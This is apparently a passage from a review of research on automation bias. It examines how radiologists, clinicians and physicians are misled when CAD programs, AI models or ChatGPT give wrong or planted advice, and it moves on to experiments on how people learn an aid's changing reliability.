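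The researchers could not hide every sign of the change. In the new set, 27 of the 60 cases had no prompts, compared with at most 13 in any earlier set. They report that the program's specificity was 27%, within its earlier range. But by their breakdown, 18 of the 30 normal cases had no prompts, which is a specificity of 60%. In each earlier set, only 6 to 11 of the 35 to 45 normal cases had no prompts.

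So the program placed fewer prompts on healthy breasts as well as cancerous ones. To a reader, this could easily have felt like an improvement, since there were fewer false prompts to dismiss. But an unmarked case was now more likely to be a cancer. At most one in four was a cancer in the earlier sets, compared with one in three in the new set.

### What the readers missed

The 20 readers recalled 52% of the cancers on average, compared with 76% for readers using the program in the trial. The 19 readers who later judged the same cases without the program recalled 68%. The average reader with the program missed about five more of the 30 cancers than the average reader without it, and recalled about one fewer of the 30 healthy women.

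| Type of case | Number of cases | Recalled with the program | Recalled without the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, prompted in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, prompted only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no prompts | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with prompts | 12 | 8% | 13% |
| Normal, no prompts | 18 | 6% | 12% |

The nine cancers without prompts account for about half of the difference in missed cancers. The difference was also statistically significant for the cancers with misplaced prompts, but it could have been due to chance for the correctly prompted ones.

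Even so, the table suggests two separate effects. Readers with the program were less willing to recall anyone. In four of the five rows, their odds of recalling a case were roughly half those of the unaided readers, whether or not the woman had cancer. For the nine cancers without prompts, their odds were less than a third of the unaided readers'. Halving the odds would have lowered recall of those cancers from 46% to about 30%, but it fell to 21%. Only the further drop from about 30% to 21% points specifically to the missing prompts.

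The program itself may have caused the general reluctance. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a later handbook chapter, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues suggest that readers who expect prompts may dismiss a doubtful case at first, trusting the program to prompt them if it matters. These readers would not consciously change their minds because a prompt was missing, but they would miss a cancer that they needed the prompt to catch.

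Another possibility is that the readers were recalling about as many women as they expected to. Those with the program recalled roughly 18 of the 60 cases, and those without it about 24. The sets in the trial had held 20 cancers on average. All of the aided readers had taken part in the trial, but only 11 of the 19 unaided readers had, so the two groups had learned to expect different things. Alberdi and colleagues argue that the high proportion of cancers can't explain the difference between the groups, because both saw the same cases. Their argument leaves out this difference in expectations, although they had signs that readers adjust to the number of cancers they anticipate.

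Readers were not randomly assigned to the groups, so the groups might also have differed in skill. But 12 of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 unaided readers, so if anything the aided group should have done better. A smaller difference is that aided readers marked their findings on a printed copy of the X-ray, while unaided readers used a blank diagram.

### Cancers that nobody could see

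Some of the cancers may have been impossible to detect on an X-ray, with or without help. To check, six of the most senior unaided readers reviewed the 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was. They estimated how many of their colleagues would recall each case, and their estimates closely matched how many unaided readers had done so (a correlation of 0.84). For some of the cancers, they reported seeing nothing even with a magnifying glass.

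Based on these verdicts, the researchers excluded six cancers as probably invisible. Of the remaining 24, readers recalled 61% with the program and 73% without it. Among those without prompts, they recalled 33% with the program and 54% without it. The gap had narrowed but was still statistically significant.

It is odd that the gap between aided and unaided readers narrowed when the six cancers were removed. If nobody could see them, both groups should have done equally badly on them, and removing them should have widened the gap. The published averages imply that unaided readers had recalled those six cases nearly half of the time, and aided readers about a fifth of the time. The unaided readers weren't recalling women at random, since they recalled only about one in eight of the healthy ones. Either the six cancers were easier to see than the senior readers thought, or something else on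 those X-rays looked suspicious.

In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) reviewed the paper reports from the earlier trial and found that in about 13.5% of the recalls of less obvious cancers, the reader had reacted to a harmless feature and had not identified the cancer as the main suspect. There were 196 such recalls with the program and 196 without it. All of these studies count such a recall as a success, and it may save the patient, but it is little evidence of whether the reader saw the cancer.

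### Did the readers notice?

After the session, Alberdi and colleagues asked the 20 aided readers how the new set of cases differed from the earlier ones, and ten replied. Four of them thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, though it had missed about twice as high a proportion. Five found its prompts more useful than in the trial, because fewer of them were distracting. Eight thought the new set had no more cancers than the earlier ones, and eight thought its cases were no harder.

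This is good evidence that some experienced professionals can use an aid through such a fall and come away unaware of it, or even pleased, but it gives little idea of how many. The researchers do not report what the other six respondents thought about the share of missed cancers, so a majority of those who replied may have noticed the problem. The views of the ten who didn't reply are also unknown. Because the questions came at the end of a single session, the answers can't show when anyone noticed, or whether more readers would have noticed in a second session.

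An observer who knew every diagnosis could easily have told from the 30 cancers that the program was missing more than before, but the readers could count only the misses that they caught themselves. The average aided reader recalled about eight of the ten cancers that the program had prompted correctly and about eight of the 20 that it had missed. Judging by those 16 cancers, the program caught half of all cancers, but it actually caught a third.

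### Looking less or judging differently

A missing prompt could lead a reader to search the X-ray less thoroughly and never see the cancer. It could also lead a reader who saw the abnormality but was unsure about it to decide it was harmless. The program's labelling warned against the second mistake, telling users not to dismiss a finding just because the device had not marked it.

Some evidence suggests that readers did this anyway. In the trial, readers' decisions about the same case differed with and without the program about 28% of the time. Much of this is probably ordinary inconsistency. But when readers were unsure about a normal case without the program, they tended to shift towards deciding against recall when they had the program. They showed no such shift for cancers. In an observational study that Alberdi and colleagues cite, researchers saw readers use the absence of a prompt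 as a reason not to recall a woman. One reader who saw a prompt on a woman with dense breasts said that without it, "I'd probably let it go".

The lesion-level analysis of the trial best shows how strong these influences were when the program was working as usual. An expert located 82 cancerous features on the X-rays of the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. The program had correctly prompted 48 of these features. Alberdi and colleagues compared how often the same readers marked each feature with and without the program. With the program, readers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to mark a feature that it had prompted correctly, and 4.7 points less likely to mark one that it had not. These effects roughly cancelled out, which is why the trial as a whole found no effect. False prompts had more influence than true ones, making readers 12.3 points more likely to mark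 a harmless area and 4.9 points more likely to judge it suspicious.

A loss of 4.7 points is far smaller than the 25-point gap between the two groups on unprompted cancers in the follow-up study, though one figure is about features and the other about whole cases. The smaller figure comes from comparing the same readers, which is a more trustworthy design. It suggests that differences between the groups, or between the sets of cases, inflated the 25-point gap.

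In *Automation bias in action*, however, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) found that readers' sensitivity fell sharply on cancers that a commercial AI program missed. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme judged 60 cases without help and, six weeks later, judged them again with the program. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the program missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the program and 39% with it.

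The readers again became less willing to recall women in general. The program had wrongly flagged the X-rays of 14 healthy women. Readers decided against recalling a median of 21% of these women when working unaided and 39% when using the program, even though it had marked their X-rays as suspicious. Judging from these medians, the odds of a recall fell by more than half for the wrongly flagged women and by about three-quarters for the cancers the program missed. This is close to the pattern in the 2004 study, but this time a difference between groups can't explain it. The order of the sessions could, because everyone worked with the program second. Anything else that made readers more reluctant to recall women by the second session would look like an effect of the program.

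Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second with the program and 0.47 times without it. The difference was statistically reliable, and the researchers interpret it as a sign that readers searched less. But a drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections. Unless readers also stopped looking much sooner, many probably looked at the cancer and judged it differently.

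Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that these readers had little previous experience with AI support, so a long record of good performance had not made them complacent. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that colleagues used to a good program might overlook a change after a software update.

These results don't show that such programs do harm overall, because a set of mammograms in which two-thirds of the women have cancer and the program misses a third of the cancers magnifies the harm from its misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in ordinary screening to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two people. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and specificity was the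 same. A working program can easily be worth having even if readers miss more of the cancers it fails to flag than they would without it. The danger is that a program gets worse while its users keep giving the same weight to the absence of a flag.

### Errors that the experimenters set by hand

Experimenters who decide for themselves which cancers get a cue can separate the effect of an aid's misses from the difficulty of the cases.

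In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, Zheng and colleagues (2001) had seven radiologists read 120 cases, 85 of which contained a mass or a cluster of tiny calcium deposits. Each radiologist read the images under five conditions. One had no cues, and the other four used every combination of two sensitivity levels (90% or 50% of abnormalities cued) and two false-cue rates (0.5 or 2.0 per image). Because the same radiologists read the same images in every condition, neither case difficulty nor differences between groups can explain the results.

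The best cues, with 90% sensitivity and few false alarms, significantly improved the radiologists' performance. As the cues got worse, performance fell, and the radiologists missed significantly more abnormalities in areas that had no cue. All seven radiologists showed the same trends. False cues mattered more for detecting masses, and missing cues mattered more for detecting calcium deposits. This is probably because the deposits are small and easy to overlook, so cues help radiologists find them, while a mass is often easy to see but hard to tell from normal tissue.

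The harm from false cues suggests that wrongly trusting the aid when it marks nothing is only part of why readers miss cancers. An aid that marks everything gives its users little reason to trust its marks, and dismissing them takes attention away from the rest of the image. However, the experiment did not test whether readers notice when an aid gets worse, because it compared aids of different quality rather than following one aid as it declined.

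Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, came closer to testing an aid that gets worse. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but then, without telling the radiologists, the researchers lowered its accuracy to 70%, making 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

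The radiologists chose the correct category far less often when the suggestion was wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Number of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, which also reports that radiologists in the very experienced group had practiced for more than 15 years on average.

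All three groups did about equally well when the aid's suggestion was right. The very experienced radiologists were therefore better at telling which suggestions were wrong, since general suspicion of the aid would also have made them reject more of its correct suggestions. Over the 40 cases, they were right about 71% of the time, roughly the same as the aid alone. The inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and would have done better to copy every suggestion. They were especially prone to follow the aid when it suggested too high a category, which in practice would mean unnecessary tests for healthy women.

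These figures don't show how many of the errors the wrong suggestions caused, because the researchers did not compare the results with radiologists' performance without AI, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging noted. Radiologists can disagree about BI-RADS categories, so some of the wrong answers would have occurred anyway. The very experienced group also had only five members.

A smaller experiment in Milan did have an unaided comparison. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations first without AI and then, at least a month later, with it. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. Recording their own reading before seeing the recommendation seems to have protected the radiologists very little. They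 followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when the recommendation came first, and gave up a correct answer for it in 33.9% when they recorded their own reading first.

Here too, the least experienced readers followed altered advice more often than the most experienced (41.7% versus 30.0% when the advice came first). With two readers at each level, the difference could easily reflect individual habits. The overall rates are well below what the figures from Dratsch and colleagues might suggest, but they count only cases where a radiologist followed the advice, whereas Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong answer.

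### Which readers the program helped and which it hindered

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) re-examined the 50 readers and 60 cancers of the earlier UK trial. They found that the best readers were not the safest from a faulty aid, although these experiments would suggest that they should be.

They scored each cancer by its difficulty, the share of readers who missed it without the program. They scored each reader by

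discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

which is 0 for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for someone who never makes a mistake. The readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76 when working unaided. Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted two curves, one for reading with the program and one for reading without it, that gave the chance of a recall for any combination of difficulty and ability. The difference between the curves was the estimated effect of the program.

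The fitted effects ran in opposite directions, so the researchers used them to group the readers and the cancers, then checked the raw results. For the 44 less discriminating readers, the program raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). Without the program, these six had recalled about 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers, so a loss of that size would eliminate their advantage.

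The second result is based on only about 90 decisions, so the 14.5 points amount to about 13 cancers that a good reader recalled without the program but not with it. The researchers also chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects lay, which makes the confidence intervals narrower than they should be. In addition, people who do best on one occasion tend to do less well on the next, whatever has changed in between. Povyakalo and colleagues discount this problem because the readers' discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, but the p-value was 0.08, which is a weak reason to dismiss it.

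The lesion-level analysis handles this problem better because Alberdi and colleagues averaged each reader's ability over both conditions, so a lucky unaided session could not by itself put someone in the top group. They still found that the best 10% to 20% of readers did worse with the program on features of moderate difficulty. Surprisingly, the program had prompted these features correctly, so missing prompts can't be the reason. The researchers suggest that prompts may mostly distract such readers, or that so many false prompts have taught them to worry less about a doubtful feature when it is prompted.

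Whatever caused the loss, the program could do little to offset it. Povyakalo and colleagues counted correct prompts for 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones. The program mostly helped with cancers that readers would have found anyway, and missed most of those where a skilled reader made the most difference.

In the experiments with suggested categories, by contrast, inexperienced radiologists did worst. Those experiments required radiologists to reject an explicit wrong answer, which takes knowledge that beginners lack. When a program fails to mark a difficult cancer, it can mislead only a reader who would have found the cancer unaided. Spelling and grammar checkers appear to have a similar effect. In an experiment by Galletta and colleagues that Alberdi and colleagues describe, the errors that the software failed to flag did more damage to the work of people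 with strong verbal skills than to that of people with weaker ones.

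## Clinicians given wrong diagnostic advice

A hospital doctor diagnosing why a patient is struggling to breathe can check a wrong suggestion against more evidence than a mammogram reader can. The doctor has the patient's symptoms, history and lab results as well as the X-ray. Some programs also display reasons for their advice, and the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic visible so that clinicians can review it. A fault in such an aid should therefore be easier to catch.

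### A model that went by the patient's age

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), an online survey of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read about patients in acute respiratory failure, whose lungs were no longer supplying the blood with enough oxygen. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Some patients had several of these conditions and some had none.

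According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, each clinician judged two patients alone, six with a model's help, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague who was always right. The model scored three possible diagnoses, including pneumonia and heart failure, from 0 to 100. For three of the six patients, the researchers deliberately biased the model. One version tended to give patients over 80 a high score for pneumonia, and another inflated the heart failure scores of patients with obesity.

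Whenever a score reached 50, about half of the clinicians (226, according to The Hospitalist) also saw an explanation in the form of a heatmap, a colored overlay showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the score. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces two of these heatmaps. In the first, a sound model has correctly given a patient a high pneumonia score, and the color covers part of a lung. In the second, the biased model has given a high score to a patient without pneumonia, and the color covers the collar bones, chest bones and spine.

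The researchers trained this model to predict age, then presented its output as a pneumonia score. Bones lose density with age, so they help a model estimate how old someone is. But pneumonia is a lung infection and can't be diagnosed from a collar bone. A clinician who understood the heatmap could therefore reject the score without knowing how often the model had been right before. Three biased cases were far too few to reveal the problem through the model's track record.

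The heatmaps made little difference. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. The sound model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.5% with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, to 61.7%. Adding heatmaps to the biased model raised accuracy by only 2.3 points, a gain that Healthcare Dive notes was not statistically significant. The biased model also worsened treatment decisions. Clinicians chose the right treatment 70.3% of the time without a model and 55.1% of the time with the biased one, whether or not they saw heatmaps.

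These averages cover all three conditions, but the age rule applied to pneumonia. If the other two scores were sound, an overall loss of 11.3 points would mean a loss of roughly 34 points on pneumonia.

MedPath's copy of the study's registration shows that the researchers expected explanations to restore part of the lost accuracy. A clinician who recognizes that a score is worthless can ignore it, and should then do about as well as without a model. Against that baseline, the heatmaps undid about a fifth of the harm, which could be due to chance.

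One likely reason is that a heatmap shows where a model found its evidence but not what that evidence was. To realize from a highlighted spine that the model is guessing the patient's age, a clinician has to know how such models go wrong. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. None of the participants were radiologists, who are more used to reading chest X-rays. The heatmaps also appeared only with scores of 50 or more. If a model wrongly gave a sick patient a lower score, there was no heatmap to inspect, so the heatmaps could help clinicians catch only false positives.

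Other researchers have tried explanations that users can check against the image. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) used 24 chest X-rays and reversed the recommendation on six. As its title indicates, the gaze data favored such explanations as a way to support checking of the image. However, eye-tracking of mammogram readers by Taib and colleagues suggested that looking in the right place isn't always enough.

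### Errors that a model made by itself

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) used a model's own mistakes rather than a crude rule such as "over 80 means pneumonia", which may not resemble the faults of a working program. Each of the 259 clinicians judged nine cases, drawn from 45 real patients with respiratory failure, the first three without the model. Three of the other six cases included at least one model score that the researchers had identified as probably harmful. About 89% of these scores were wrong.

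For the conditions with suspect scores, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when working alone and 50% when they saw the scores. With the scores, they treated more of the patients who didn't have the condition (55%, up from 40%) and failed to treat more of those who did (41%, up from 31%).

For a second group of clinicians, the program replaced the suspect scores with the message "the model defers to you". Unneeded treatment returned to its original level of 41%, but clinicians still left 42% of the patients who had the condition untreated. Everyone in this group had confirmed before starting that a withheld score was not evidence for or against the condition. Many seem to have taken it as a "no" anyway, much as some mammogram readers took a missing prompt as a sign of health.

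Haste, another possible explanation, doesn't fit the results well. The unaided cases always came first, so clinicians may have hurried through the later ones and selected fewer treatments, but that should also have reduced unneeded treatment, which didn't fall. The fixed order makes the harm harder to measure. Clinicians who saw the suspect scores did 12 points worse than clinicians working alone, but only 5 points worse than the group with withheld scores, who reached these cases at the same stage of the survey. The harm from seeing the scores probably lies between these figures.

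### Dermatologists who ignored most of the advice

Clinicians can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatology professionals to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". After each rating, they saw an AI program's rating and could revise their own. The program was wrong on five images, which the researchers had picked at random. Participants knew from the start that the program was about 80% accurate, but they learned the right answers only at the end.

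In Liu's reanalysis, accuracy on the five images with wrong advice fell from 51% before the advice to 44% after it. On the other 19 images, it rose from about 67% to 70%, according to the published counts. The five images were evidently harder than the rest, although they were chosen at random. Because the program was right on most images, the small gains outweighed the losses, and overall accuracy rose by one percentage point.

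The counts also show how participants responded to each combination of first answer and advice.

| First answer | Program's advice | Number of judgments | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 99.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 10.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 85.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 0.5% |

Participants changed a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice only 82 times. They kept a wrong answer after seeing correct advice far more often, in 1,245 judgments. The program alone was right on 79% of the images, while the dermatologists using it were right on 65%. Part of that gap exists because the scoring counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong, and the program never gave such a rating.

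Participants showed little sign of knowing which advice to doubt, though they seemed skeptical overall. On average, they moved about a tenth of the way toward the program's rating, whether it was right or wrong. They moved further for correct advice, by a very small but statistically reliable amount. When the program contradicted them, they gave up a right answer 14% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time.

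That last comparison makes the dermatologists look worse than they were, because a small change in rating could spoil a right answer more easily than it could correct a clearly wrong one. Suppose a lesion is malignant, so that any rating above 60 counts as right. A dermatologist who starts at 65 and drops 7 points after wrong advice is now wrong, while one who starts at 35 has to rise 26 points after correct advice to be right.

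Even an aid with only a slight influence can do harm if it gets worse. Correct advice raised dermatologists' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 7. If they kept using the program in the same way, it would reduce their overall accuracy once it was wrong on more than about 31% of images.

Liu's figures can also be compared with those from the art experiment, which had the same design but used people without special expertise. Misleading advice lowered these participants' accuracy from 51% to 34%. They gave up about a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong, while the dermatologists gave up about 15%. But they also accepted about 31% of the corrections that would have helped them, while the dermatologists accepted 10%. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the dermatologists seem to have been more resistant to both good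 and bad advice.

### Errors written into a chatbot's diagnoses

A chatbot can give a wrong diagnosis along with fluent reasons for it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group got the original recommendations, and the other got a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

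Reviewers scored the quality of the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given the original recommendations averaged 84.9% and those given the altered ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. Physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones.

If these scores cover all six cases, they probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups had sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted gap on the three altered cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the gap may have been larger among those who did.

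Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors induced automation bias, but their comparison doesn't establish this because neither group worked without ChatGPT. Even physicians who noticed every error and ignored the bad advice would have lacked the help that the other group got on those cases. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm of being misled with the loss of good advice, in unknown proportions.

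*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a program that suggested diagnoses while doctors were still talking to the patient. The researchers did not plant its errors. When the program's suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it reached the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for doctors who didn't see it. The difference was not statistically significant. Many of these cases would probably have misled doctors without the program, so the 56.9% figure alone would overstate its effect.

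A second trial used the same kind of planted errors to test a warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. A randomly chosen half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so at least some of the errors were within the unwarned physicians' ability to catch. The warning may have worked simply by drawing physicians' attention to the cases that needed a second look.

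### How far expertise protected

Longer training seems to give some protection against wrong advice. In the 2025 study of respiratory failure, seeing the suspect scores lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the first group had only 66 participants. But the difference is consistent with *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, which found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice.

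In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced mammogram readers were better at telling which advice was wrong. The more experienced dermatologists seem simply to have followed less advice overall. They trusted the program less and were more likely to reject its advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Experience made almost no difference to how much the dermatologists gained from the program. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among those with up to five years in the field, and from 64.1% to 65.2% among those with more. This may be because the more experienced group was hardly more accurate on this task to begin with, so it had little extra knowledge to help it spot a wrong answer. Years in practice are a poor measure of expertise when diagnosing from a single photograph, without the patient's history or the chance to examine the skin.

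In 2020, Tschandl and colleagues tested a faulty skin-cancer aid on clinicians with different levels of experience. Clinicians using a sound program did better than clinicians or the program alone, according to the review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*. Wrong advice was more likely to mislead less experienced clinicians, but Küper and colleagues note that it could mislead experienced ones too. Gaube and colleagues similarly found that substantial numbers of radiologists repeatedly followed inaccurate diagnostic advice.

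There is little evidence that knowing about AI helps. The physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite their 20-hour course, but the study had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether they would have done even worse without the course. In the respiratory study, clinicians who had used decision-support tools at work lost 9 points with the suspect scores, while the others lost 12. The difference is small, the researchers describe the comparison as exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

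### Whether anyone asked them

None of these studies reports, as a main result, whether participants said they had noticed wrong advice. Most infer from participants' accuracy whether they noticed. Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* quotes the 2023 study's conclusion that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models". But a clinician could recognize that the pneumonia score was nonsense, still think pneumonia likely in an 85-year-old who was struggling to breathe, and be counted as fooled on the basis of accuracy.

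Other questions bore more directly on whether clinicians noticed wrong advice. After the task, the dermatologists rated statements such as "I believe in the system", and those who trusted the program more followed more of its advice, both right and wrong. The questionnaire didn't ask which advice had looked suspicious. In the 2025 respiratory study, clinicians rated the difficulty of each case on a four-point scale. Clinicians who noticed a conflict between a suspect score and the patient might have found the case harder, but the average rating hardly changed, from 1.17 without a model to 1.20 with the scores. This is weak evidence that most clinicians didn't feel much conflict.

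*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small 2026 experiment mostly with nurses, measured trust and acceptance separately for each recommendation. On average, participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, so they had some sense of the difference, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. A vague doubt may not be enough to make someone reject plausible advice, especially if checking it takes effort or the case description lacks the necessary facts.

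These experiments were too short to test whether people notice that an aid has become less reliable. Participants saw between 6 and 24 pieces of advice, so few that even a perfect observer could have missed a moderate decline. Participants could still catch individual errors.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physicians could edit before "sending", according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them.

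On average, the doctors caught one faulty draft in three, and only one doctor corrected all four. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors. The total number of misses was barely higher than that minimum implies, so all four errors must have been about equally hard to catch, and one or two nearly impossible ones can't explain the low average.

Edits are a more direct sign than diagnostic accuracy that a doctor noticed an error, but they can still mislead. A doctor may remove an error by accident while rewriting a sentence, or notice a minor one and leave it in. Doctors also make mistakes in replies they write themselves, so the result doesn't show that the drafts made the replies worse overall.

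Of the 20 doctors, 19 found the drafts helpful and 14 agreed that they were accurate, as most of the drafts were. Eighteen agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, although at least 17 of those 18 had let a faulty draft through.

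## Sudden falls in reliability: ship classification and chess

Researchers in Perth, Australia, gave users a far better chance to notice a change than the clinicians had. Students classified 120 or 160 ships with the help of an aid. After each ship, they saw the right answer and then estimated how likely the aid was to be right about the next one. For most of the students, the aid's reliability changed abruptly partway through, without warning.

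*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) describes two of the three experiments, and a companion paper from the same year describes the other. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the estimates from all three to look for the rule that had produced them. They used data from 240 of the 260 students, excluding 20 who did not seem to be engaging with the question, for example because they left the answer slider at its starting position more than half the time.

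### Three patterns of change

Students saw each ship as a small white circle on a chart of the sea and used a set of rules to put it into one of six classes, such as cargo vessel. They chose a class and said how confident they were. Then they saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The next screen showed the right answer beside their own decision and the aid's. There they moved a slider between 0 and 100 to answer "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?"

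| Experiment | Group | Reliability of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High start | 90% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| 1 | Low start | 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| 2 | High start | 95%, 55%, 95% and 55%, for 40 ships each |
| 2 | Low start | 55%, 95%, 55% and 95%, for 40 ships each |
| 2 | Constant | 75% for all 160 ships |
| 3 | Small drop | 90% for 40 ships, 70% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
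| 3 | Medium drop | 90% for 40 ships, 50% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
| 3 | Large drop | 90% for 40 ships, 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

The third experiment most closely resembles a trusted aid developing a fault. The aid started out good, failed for a while and recovered, and the groups differed only in how badly it failed. This was also the only experiment in which the researchers told students anything about the aid's reliability. They said at the start that it had been right 90% of the time, which was true until the fault began.

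After a change in the aid's reliability, the students' estimates moved in the right direction on average but never fully caught up. The most recent outcome also strongly affected the estimates, which were noticeably lower just after the aid had been wrong than just after it had been right.

In this task, this reaction was a mistake. In the 90% phases of the third experiment, the aid made exactly one error in every ten ships. If the researchers placed that error at random within each ten, one error would directly follow another only about 1% of the time. Students therefore marked the aid down just when its next answer was almost certain to be right. They can't have learned this habit from the aid, so they probably already had it. It may serve them well outside the laboratory, where faults often cause errors in clusters. Strickland and colleagues point out that a strong response to recent errors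 would help an operator whose aid had just come under attack.

Some of the failure to catch up may come from the slider, which the researchers reset to 50 before every answer so that students would give a fresh estimate each time. People's answers tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. A pull toward 50 would make estimates too low when the aid was right 90% of the time and too high when it was right 30% of the time, which would look much like incomplete learning.

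### A slow learner and a fast one

The rule that best fitted the students' estimates is a version of the delta rule, a standard model of how people and animals learn from experience. In its simple form,

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

where the outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The part in brackets is the surprise. For someone who thinks that the aid is right 90% of the time, a correct answer is a surprise of only 0.1 and an error is a surprise of −0.9. If the learning rate is 0.03, an error lowers the estimate by 2.7 percentage points and a correct answer raises it by 0.3.

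After a change in the aid, the average gap between the estimate and the new reliability shrinks by the same fraction with every case. At a rate of 0.03, half of the gap remains after about 23 cases and 30% after 40. At a rate of 0.35, half of it is gone in under two cases. The slower rate gives a steady estimate that stays out of date long after a change. The faster rate adapts almost at once, but the estimate fluctuates because one error from a good aid lowers it from 90% to below 60%.

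The students' estimates had features of both, and a single rate could not reproduce them. A rate high enough to match the effect of the latest outcome gave the wrong long-run pattern. Strickland and colleagues got a better fit by assuming that each student runs two learners at once, a slow one and a fast one. In this model, the student normally reports the slow learner's estimate. When the two estimates differ by more than some threshold, the student infers that the aid has changed and reports the fast learner's estimate.

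The group that began the first experiment with a 90% aid had average rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and an average threshold of 31 percentage points. A student with these values who starts at 90% and sees two errors and then a correct answer behaves as follows.

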